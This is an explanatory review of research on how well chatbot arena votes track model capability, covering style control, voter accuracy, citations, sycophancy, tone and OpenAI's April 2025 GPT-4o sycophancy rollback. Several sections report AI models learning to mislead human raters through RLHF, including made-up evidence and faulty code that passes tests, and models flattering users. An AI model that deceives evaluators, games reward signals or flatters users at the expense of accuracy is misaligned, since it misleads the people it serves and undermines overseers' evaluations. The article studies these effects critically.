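Compar:IA's users can also ask follow-up questions before they vote, and 11.3% of the battles in the formatting analysis had at least two user turns by then. A standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% better odds of winning in single-turn battles and 7.4% better odds in multi-turn battles. For an evenly matched answer, that would raise the win rate from 50% to 56.5% in single-turn battles and to 51.8% in multi-turn battles. The single-turn figure is not directly comparable with the 19% above because the team limited the influence of extreme answers for this comparison. After adjusting for length and language, the link with bold was 15.8% in single-turn battles and 3.1% in multi-turn battles. The link with vocabulary variety barely changed, at 16.2% and 13.7%.

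One explanation is that bold text helps a reader find the main points when she has little else to judge by. After a few exchanges, she has also seen how each model handles a correction and whether it keeps track of what she said, so the formatting may matter less. Zilinskas and colleagues connect this with a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, which found that headings and emphasis in teaching materials help people learn. But they caution that users choose whether to continue. Those who ask follow-ups may have different questions or habits, and may care less about formatting from the start.

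If the explanation is right, it is a problem for arenas, because the votes that best reflect working with a model for a while are a small minority on both sites. Most votes come after a single exchange, and only about 18% of the prompts that LMArena classified in mid-2025 belonged to multi-turn conversations.

### Did the adjusted ranking track capability better?

Adjusting for presentation changed Compar:IA's ranking considerably. When the regression adjusted for formatting alone, Mistral Large dropped from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When it also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43.

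Compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own version of style control, switched on by default. On 27 July 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted list is more believable if GPT-5.3 is expected to beat Mistral Medium, but that expectation comes from other evaluations, and other pairs look no better after adjustment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in both lists, though Pro scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

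Zilinskas and colleagues tested style control more systematically by comparing three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven benchmarks that don't rely on votes. If style control removes bias and leaves capability, the adjusted ranking should agree better with these benchmarks. The researchers matched only models they could identify as the same version and measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

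Across 38 models, the raw ranking's correlation with the Epoch index was 0.717, and controlling for formatting lowered it to 0.703. The correlation fell from 0.753 to 0.741 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.699 to 0.655 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. None of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero, although the interval for FrontierMath only just included zero.

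Also controlling for length and language lowered the correlation with the Epoch index to 0.635. Of the seven benchmarks, only Aider Polyglot, a coding test, correlated better with the adjusted ranking than with the raw one, and that comparison covered just ten models.

These results are weak evidence that adjustment does harm, and they don't show that it helps. On the Epoch index, the interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.079 to a gain of 0.054, so a large improvement is unlikely for those 38 models. Five of the benchmarks had only 10 to 17 matched models, so those comparisons could have missed a large improvement. The seven results are not independent, because many of the same models appear in several of them. The Epoch comparison also lacks GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved the most.

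The team also compared Compar:IA with Chatbot Arena's ranking of July 2026. Formatting control raised the agreement from 0.792 to 0.800 against the raw overall list, and from 0.701 to 0.773 against the style-controlled list for French prompts. These changes were also too small to be conclusive, but they suggest why agreement between two arenas is a poor test of either. Similar adjustments may make two arenas' rankings more alike without making them better measures of capability.

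### Bias or quality?

The trouble with style control is that a longer or better organised answer may be a better answer. The user with the broken order sheet might receive two replies that both blame stray spaces in the product names, but only the second explains, in numbered steps, how to find the affected rows, remove the spaces and check the new total. The second reply deserves to win, but the regression records only that the answer with more words and list items won. If this happens often, the coefficients for length and lists go up, and a habitually thorough model loses points for being thorough.

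Conversely, a model may add headings to a thin answer, and voters may prefer it because of them. Both explanations push the same coefficients in the same direction, so collecting more votes of the same kind will not show which is right.

Arena's correction for screen position is easier to justify than one for length. Whether an answer appears on the left has nothing to do with its quality, so any advantage from position must be a bias. But when a model solves a problem step by step, the working makes the answer longer and a correct result more likely. LMSYS gave this example in 2024 when it acknowledged that its analysis could not separate length from quality. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) gives the same warning about its adjustment for emotional tone.

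Several patterns in Zilinskas and colleagues' data could mean either that formatting wins votes or that better models organise their answers better. Models with higher raw ratings used more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60, which was still 0.46 after style control. Bold text went with 11.0% better odds of winning when the analysis allowed for which model wrote each answer, and 29.1% when it did not, so a large part of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. The change in a model's rating after adjustment had a correlation of −0.98 with its average formatting. This confirms that the adjustment takes points from heavy formatters, as intended, but does not show whether they had earned those points.

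Goedecke's own argument has the same problem. He writes that longer answers seem better "by virtue of containing more facts", but calls this purely a matter of style. Extra facts are content, and whether they improve the answer depends on whether they are true and the user needed them. He has a better argument when he contrasts picking the nicer of two answers with trying to finish a piece of work. Someone debugging a program wants the answer that helps her fix it fastest, and padding may slow her down in a way she would not notice when voting. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from people who use the answers.

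### Changing the style and keeping the content

An experiment can isolate the effect of length better than a regression because the researcher decides which answer gets the extra words. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features this way: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For the first three, they took 100 one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else. A second rewrite removed the feature. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

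Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For every feature except vagueness, the judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who also had to explain their choices. Three of the researchers judged the vague answers because the questions were about their own field.

In the pairs with a clear majority, people chose the longer, padded version only 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. But they preferred the more structured version in about 90% of pairs. They were evenly divided over answers that agreed more warmly with the user.

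Jargon is the clearest example of what the experiment adds. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from a collection of preference data used for training. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time. Taken alone, that suggests people slightly prefer technical language. But when the researchers changed the jargon and tried to keep the rest the same, people rejected it four times out of five. This is probably because technical terms in ordinary data tend to appear in answers that are better for other reasons. The people and questions also differed between the two sets, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a change of people alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

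The experiment's results for length and structure also differ from LMSYS's first style-control estimates. In the 2024 votes, length had by far the largest coefficient and formatting mattered little. In the experiment, structure won votes, but length without new content lost them. If arena voters behave like the participants, much of the length coefficient reflects what longer answers contain, and adjusting for length takes away points that some models earned.

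There are reasons not to accept that conclusion fully. The participants had to justify their choices in writing, which probably made them read more carefully than unpaid voters on a website. Length had about the same relation to people's choices in the preference data as in the experiment, so the contrast with Chatbot Arena may come from different groups of people. The published agreement rates also imply that all three judges agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs, compared with two in five of the structure pairs. Finally, the paper's appendix prints an instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the most striking result harder to check.

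### Reward models like padding more than people do

Bharadwaj and colleagues put the same pairs to four reward models. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, both far above the human rates. They also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, while the human judges usually preferred the specific one. They chose the more structured version and the more flattering version about as often as people did, though on flattery they disagreed with the human majority in about 40% of pairs. Three commercial chatbots, also tested as judges, chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, much more often than people did.

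These figures describe automated judges and aren't evidence about voters. A researcher who uses a chatbot in place of arena voters may find a strong preference for long answers that the voters don't share. A chatbot trained to score well with such a reward model will also learn to write longer answers than people asked for, so some of the wordiness that critics blame on arena voters may come from training.

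The reward models' bias can be at least partly corrected. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled version was always the worse one. The models' preference for the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and their preference for jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human rate. Their performance on a general test of reward models dropped by only about 0.9%. Arena operators can't retrain voters this way, so they have to either accept the voters' preferences or adjust for them afterwards.

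### What an experiment would leave open

An arena could run the same kind of test on real votes by showing some users an answer with headings and bold text and others the same answer in plain paragraphs. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them. The researchers also predicted that if their explanation for the multi-turn result is right, and formatting works by guiding the reader's eye, adding it should change more votes in single-turn battles than in longer ones.

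Such a trial would show how many votes the formatting itself wins, but not whether those votes should count. Someone following six steps in a spreadsheet can use a numbered list more easily than a dense paragraph with the same words, so the list is part of the help. Someone who wants to know which model is more likely to find the fault in a formula should ignore the formatting. The raw ranking suits the first person better, and a well-founded adjusted ranking would suit the second. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings and state what the adjustment removes. The gap between a model's two ranks would then show how much its position depends on presentation. GPT-5.3 on Compar:IA, for example, ranks 47th in one and first in the other.

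## Do voters pick the correct answer?

To tell whether a particular vote was wrong, someone has to check the answers independently of the vote, because the link between votes and length or bold text can't establish this. Several teams have run such checks since 2024. Their results range from voters agreeing with experts about three-quarters of the time to voters doing no better than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team defined a wrong vote.

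### Crowd votes against expert judgment

Chiang and colleagues, who ran Chatbot Arena, made the first check for its founding paper. For each of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, they randomly selected 160 battles against GPT-4 Turbo, then the top-ranked model. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students had to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

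Voters agreed with each expert in 73% to 83% of battles. The two experts agreed with each other in 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no definite answer. They attributed voters' lower agreement with the experts mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they sound, because GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents. The crowd favoured it in 81% of the Llama battles and the first expert in 89%. Two people voting at random at those rates would agree in 75% of battles, both picking GPT-4 Turbo in 73% and Llama in 2%. The crowd and the first expert actually agreed in 72.8%. For the other three comparisons between crowd and expert, the same calculation gives 67% to 73%, and the actual rates were 74% to 83%. The calculation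 ignores ties, which would lower the baseline if there were many. In the GPT-3.5 battles, even the experts agreed with each other only 4 points more often than the baseline, so close agreement on these prompts may be unrealistic for anyone.

The win rates are more informative. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against Llama, and 87% and 89% of the two experts' votes. These rates correspond to a lead on the arena's scale of about 250 points for the crowd and 330 or 370 for the experts. The crowd put the models in the right order but understated the gap, and it did the same with GPT-3.5.

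Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the voter chose an answer with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the voter chose an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

Surge sells expert evaluation and runs its own leaderboard, so it stands to gain if developers lose faith in volunteer votes. Its figure may still be right, but its post does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. The treatment of ties alone could change what the result means. If every verdict was a choice between two answers, random votes would disagree with Surge's reviewers half the time, so 52% disagreement is slightly worse than chance. If "tie" was a third possible verdict, random votes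 would disagree about two-thirds of the time, and 52% would be better than chance. The cake pan example shows that an answer with a plain error can win a vote, but without a published method, Surge's percentage is poor evidence of how often that happens.

Disagreement also doesn't always mean that someone is mistaken. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025), Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science undergraduates to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged qualities like reasoning and organisation separately. Their agreement never rose above 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and for some qualities it was below zero. A reviewer who rejects half the votes on prompts like these may only have different tastes from the voters.

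### Battles with one right answer

Mathematics avoids this problem because many questions have one answer that anyone can check. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws such questions from a public set of 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes from April to July 2025. GPT-5.2 picked out 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer, then it and Gemini 3 Flash graded both answers in each battle. The researchers kept the 2,143 battles in which the two graders agreed.

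Exactly one answer was correct in 23% of these battles, or about 490. Voters picked it 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer, because Jung and colleagues do not separate the two. They read through the mistakes and found that voters went wrong on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots, where a voter can only catch an error by redoing the calculation.

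Both answers were correct in another 67% of the battles. Voters could have called these ties, but they chose a winner in 56% of them. That makes about 800 votes, more than twice the roughly 365 in which the voter picked the only correct answer. So even in mathematics, something other than the correctness of the result decided most of the votes for one model over another. It may have been something useful, like a clearer derivation. Jung and colleagues found no single winning style. They labelled 50% of the winning answers concise and 48% elaborate.

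This is the best direct evidence about single votes, though it probably overstates voters' accuracy a little. The graders were language models, and dropping the battles on which they disagreed may have removed the harder problems, where people would make more mistakes. It also provides little evidence about subjects in which voters can't work out the answer themselves.

More than 1,000 of the same votes come from battles in which the user typed only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters chose a winner in 79% of these battles. They may have preferred the friendlier reply, but their choices reveal almost nothing about the models' capability.

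### Citations that do not support the claim

People who ask a factual question often can't judge the answer by reading it, and may look for signs of reliability instead, such as cited sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 12,652 votes on models that search the web, which they collected in a separate part of Chatbot Arena between March and May 2025. They added citations to the Bradley–Terry regression, just as style control adds length, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

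They then tested whether the content of the citations affected votes. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into single claims and compared each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. With either coefficient, an answer with one standard deviation more citations of that type than an equally good rival would win about 57 votes in 100. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

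This suggests that voters seldom open the links, but it doesn't show that they chose false answers, since a claim can be true even if the cited page is irrelevant. The result is a correlation from a fairly small sample, and voters may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. In a separate check of 100 votes, three experts agreed with the user 68% of the time after Miroyan and colleagues excluded ties. Guessing would be expected to produce 50% agreement.

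Another of their experiments reflects better on voters. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena both with and without web search, and turned off citations so that links couldn't influence the votes. Over 544 battles, neither version had a clear lead. But on prompts that asked for a fact, voters favoured the version that had searched, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.012). Voters may have recognised better information, or they may have liked the more specific dates and figures that a search tends to produce. Factual prompts were also only one of several kinds that the team tested, so the result needs repeating.

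### When a model learns to convince

Voters could get worse at picking the correct answer if training on human approval taught models to make errors that people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small model, Llama 2 7B, and a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid readers then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was right. They earned twice as much for a correct decision.

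Readers approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, Wen and colleagues found that readers accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The trained model argued more consistently and made up more believable evidence. In a programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests. Evaluators, who had ten minutes and could run the code, also accepted more of the faulty programs after training (47.9%) than before it (29.6%).

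A 2026 paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment, which many people had taken as proof that ordinary training makes models misleading. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the story at all. Under those conditions the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

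Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories restored, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They had the computing budget to rerun only one of the three experiments, and they did not repeat the tests on human readers. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defended the design, arguing that many companies also cut long texts during training and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long document.

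The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence that training on arena votes normally makes a model deceptive. It is stronger evidence about the readers, who accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, whatever had made it so persuasive. Even before the model was trained, their verdicts were wrong 41% of the time on a choice between two options, although they had the story to consult and a bonus for being right. An arena voter who pastes in a long contract and asks what it allows is in much the same position, but without the bonus.

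### Ten chatbots, two kinds of test

A ranking combines thousands of votes, so none of this settles whether the ranking is wrong. In the RSI Arena study of October 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same unfinished language model from NVIDIA and up to six days to turn it into a chatbot. The researchers compared the ten closely matched chatbots' benchmark results with human ratings from blind battles, held at a conference and online.

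They measured each chatbot's progress on 12 benchmarks as the share of the gap it had closed between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's finished version, then took the median. Progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73. Zilinskas and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.717, between Compar:IA's raw ranking and the Epoch index across 38 models. In both cases, people tended to prefer the more capable models.

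Competition mathematics was an exception. The correlation with human ratings was 0.10 for the AIME contest and −0.30 for the HMMT contest. The chatbot with the best AIME score ranked eighth of ten with voters. It had learned to reason at great length before answering, which the benchmark allowed, but the arena capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the site had to ask it for a final answer. People often saw a short or forced reply and couldn't tell how good the chatbot was at mathematics.

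Answer length predicted the ratings about as well as benchmark progress did, with a correlation of 0.78. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes overall, 57% when the two lengths were within 20% of each other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this preference for longer answers was probably justified, since the lowest-rated chatbot wrote a fifth of its answers in fewer than 150 characters, or about 25 words, which is rarely enough to explain anything.

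All these correlations are based on only ten chatbots, however many people voted, so they could change a lot if one or two chatbots changed places. Huang, Wang and colleagues calculate that with ten models a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 0.73 correlation exceeds that threshold, but a standard approximation puts the true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. For AIME, the range is roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The study therefore doesn't show whether voters ignore mathematical ability or reward it quite strongly. AIME also has only 30 problems, so the chatbots' scores on it are uncertain.

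The voters seem to have paid attention. Huang, Wang and colleagues mixed in battles in which one answer was off-topic, and people rejected that answer in 100 of 102 cases. This result doesn't fit Surge's description of users who skim for two seconds, though the researchers discarded almost a quarter of the ordinary votes, partly because some people had voted too fast to have read both answers.

The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to improve the chatbots. This time, the changes in human ratings and in benchmark progress were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.19, though ten models are again too few to rule out a real link. The chatbot that had come last gained 172 points on NVIDIA's version, even after style control, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even if voters generally prefer capable models, a rise in one model's rating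 doesn't necessarily mean that it has become more capable.

A much larger check by Arena itself found a weaker connection between preference and truth. *Factuality in the Arena*, published in July 2026, used AI agents to search the web and verify more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. The agents judged 87% of the claims in the text arena to be true. Across models, factuality scores correlated positively but only weakly with preference scores, and Arena called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated.

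This is consistent with the 0.73 because the factuality score measures something narrower than capability. It is based on the average truth of an answer's claims, so a model that refuses to answer can't lose, while a detailed answer has more chances to be wrong. Arena's own *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. But someone who wants to know how far to trust a model's statements will learn little from its preference ranking.

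### Random errors and shared errors

A ranking can be right even when a quarter of the votes are wrong, depending on which votes are wrong. Suppose two models meet in 1,000 battles, each with exactly one correct answer. The stronger model is right in 600 and the weaker in 400. Voters who always chose the correct answer would give the stronger model 60% of the votes, a lead of about 70 rating points.

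Now suppose that voters pick the wrong answer 26% of the time, whichever model wrote it. That is the error rate in Jung and colleagues' mathematics battles if none of the votes were ties. The stronger model keeps 444 of the 600 votes it should have won and gains 104 by mistake, for a total of 548. Its lead falls to 33 rating points. There is about a one in a thousand chance that the weaker model would finish ahead by chance. With only 100 battles, that rises to about one in six, so random errors need many votes to cancel out.

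Suppose instead that the weaker model writes more confidently and that voters tend to trust confident answers. They reject the stronger model's correct answers 40% of the time, which makes 240 mistakes, and the weaker model's correct answers only 5% of the time, which makes 20. The voters are still wrong in 260 of 1,000 battles, as before, but now the weaker model wins.

| Voters' errors | Wrong votes | Votes for the stronger model | Its lead in points |
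|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 70 |
| Random | 260 | 548 | 33 |
| Shared preference for confidence | 260 | 380 | −85 |

More votes would not help. They would narrow the confidence interval around −85 and make the wrong order look more certain.

The founding paper's expert check looks like the random case, because the crowd got the order right but understated the gap. But a shared bias too weak to overturn such a large lead could have produced the same result. Zhao and colleagues simulated random errors by replacing 10% of about 55,000 public votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one kept its place and the other two moved five places in a ranking of 64. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so none had many votes to average out the noise. Chatbot Arena now has over 9 million text votes, so random errors of this size matter much less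 there.

Voters who are impressed by an irrelevant citation or a fluent false argument make the shared kind of error, because the same answer would mislead many of them. These errors don't change the ranking if every model benefits from them equally. In the example above, the stronger model loses its lead only when the mistakes against it outnumber the mistakes in its favour by more than 100 in 1,000 battles. But between two leading models, one might be right in 510 battles and the other in 490, and a surplus of just over 10 mistakes against the stronger model would then reverse their order.

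## Do voters reward flattery and a pleasant tone?

People may also vote for an answer because it agrees with them. Suppose the user with the broken order sheet adds that her formula must be fine and the price table is probably out of date. One model replies that she is right and offers to help update the prices. The other replies that the prices are current and stray spaces in the product names cause the errors. If she votes for the first answer, she rewards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Unlike bold text, which can appeal to any reader, agreement appeals mainly to the person who wrote the prompt, who is also the judge in an arena.

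### Agreement in recorded preferences

Researchers looked for a preference for flattery in training data before they looked for it in arena votes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They used these features in a regression to predict which answer people had picked. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

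In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers chose between an answer that convincingly endorsed it and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was hard because the team had picked each false answer as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts, and the workers could not look anything up. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the test shows how often a good argument misleads a third party rather than how people react to being corrected.

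Arena users sometimes vote on answers to their own claims. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined such votes in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They sampled up to 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes and kept the 12,759 in which the user had made a claim. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also assessed whether the claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human labels in about 92% of test cases.

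Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of battles, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in 51.8%. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time, the rate expected from a 63-point rating lead. That is slightly more than the advantage LMSYS found for an answer one standard deviation longer. But the agreeableness figures are not adjusted for length or for which models wrote the answers, and some of the more agreeable answers were probably better.

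The table shows the gap between the two shares, in percentage points, for several kinds of claim. A positive number means people leaned towards the more agreeable answer. Community Alignment is a research dataset of answer comparisons made by annotators in five countries.

| The user's claim | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.2 | +4.1 |
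| About the user's own actions or work, valid | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Factual, contested | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fairly summarizes their three datasets together, but it fits Chatbot Arena less well. The largest gap they list for the arena is for moral claims that the grader considered invalid, where a good adviser should push back. The gap also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones.

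The 23.4 figure may be imprecise, because the researchers listed any group with more than 100 examples, and a group near that size would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. Most of the listed groups also have gaps above the overall 8.6, so the unlisted ones must include smaller gaps. Still, the annotators in Community Alignment, who were taking part in a study of values, leaned slightly against answers that validated invalid moral claims. The contrast suggests that how much people reward agreement depends on who they are and what the site asks them to do.

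### Rating an adviser who takes your side

Experiments can test the effect of agreement more directly than votes like these. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They imagined being the poster and read an AI answer that sided either with them or with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

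In both experiments, people who got the supportive answer rated its quality 9% higher, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. They reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right. They were 28% less willing to apologise or make amends in the first experiment and 10% less willing in the second.

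Participants didn't seem to think that they were choosing comfort over quality. In their own words, they described the supportive chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the other group did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the version of the study published in *Science* had more than 2,400 participants and again found no difference in how objective people found the two kinds of AI. One reason may be that chatbots seldom tell users outright that they are right. For example, when one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model replied in measured, academic language that this seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that giving the answers a neutral, machine-like tone did not change the effect.

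The second experiment has limits as evidence about arenas. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being supported, and a tactful critic might have scored better. Each participant also rated only one chatbot, while an arena voter sees two answers side by side, which could make flattery easier to notice or criticism more irritating.

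Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was the default chatbot with no special instructions, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Another was a more reasonable critic than theirs, which put accuracy before agreement but stayed respectful. Of the other two, one was mildly sycophantic and one strongly so. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

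People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default on any of these ratings. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences, but they should have detected a strong preference for extra flattery.

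The default version was already quite agreeable. On one benchmark it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the default version was accurate 59.6% of the time and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. If arena voters react like these participants, a developer would gain little by making a typical chatbot more flattering but would lose votes by making it more willing to disagree.

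Users who rated the blunter assistant lower were not necessarily penalizing it for being right or turning down better help. The accuracy figures come from separate benchmarks, while the participants were discussing matters of opinion or their own drafts. Criticism also didn't produce detectably better emails, at least as graded by a language model.

People can recognise sycophancy when a researcher asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people call both kinds of chatbot objective, because someone can notice that a chatbot is sycophantic and still think its verdict on their quarrel is fair. Arena voters aren't asked about flattery, so they have no particular reason to look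 for it.

### Chatbot Arena's test of tone

An answer can also sound warm without agreeing with anything. In 2025 the arena's operators noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones and tested whether this was winning them votes. Chen and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the style-control regression. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's side of the conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the subject itself.

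The coefficient for positive tone was strongly positive, even after Chen and colleagues removed the formatting features. Neutral and negative tones had negative coefficients. In the raw win rates Arena published, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%, equivalent to rating leads of about 100 and 220 points. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative.

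Very negative answers were an exception, beating negative answers 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. The operators attribute this to some users asking a chatbot to insult or "roast" them, a request that a politely neutral answer doesn't fulfill. So part of the apparent preference for emotion is a preference for answers that do what the user asked.

The raw win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters ignore tone. The regression controls for this, but not for differences between individual answers. A refusal, for instance, is likely to sound neutral or mildly negative, but it may lose because it didn't help.

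When the regression controlled for style, tone and emojis, xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's plainer Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. Critics of the arena would have predicted these changes. As with length, though, a model that falls after adjustment may be capable as well as cheerful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company training a chatbot to be too agreeable happened in ChatGPT, outside any arena. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) admitted that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

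During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI thinks users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of a user, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

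Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. Those with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but their hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the user results than to the testers' concerns and launched the update.

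By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

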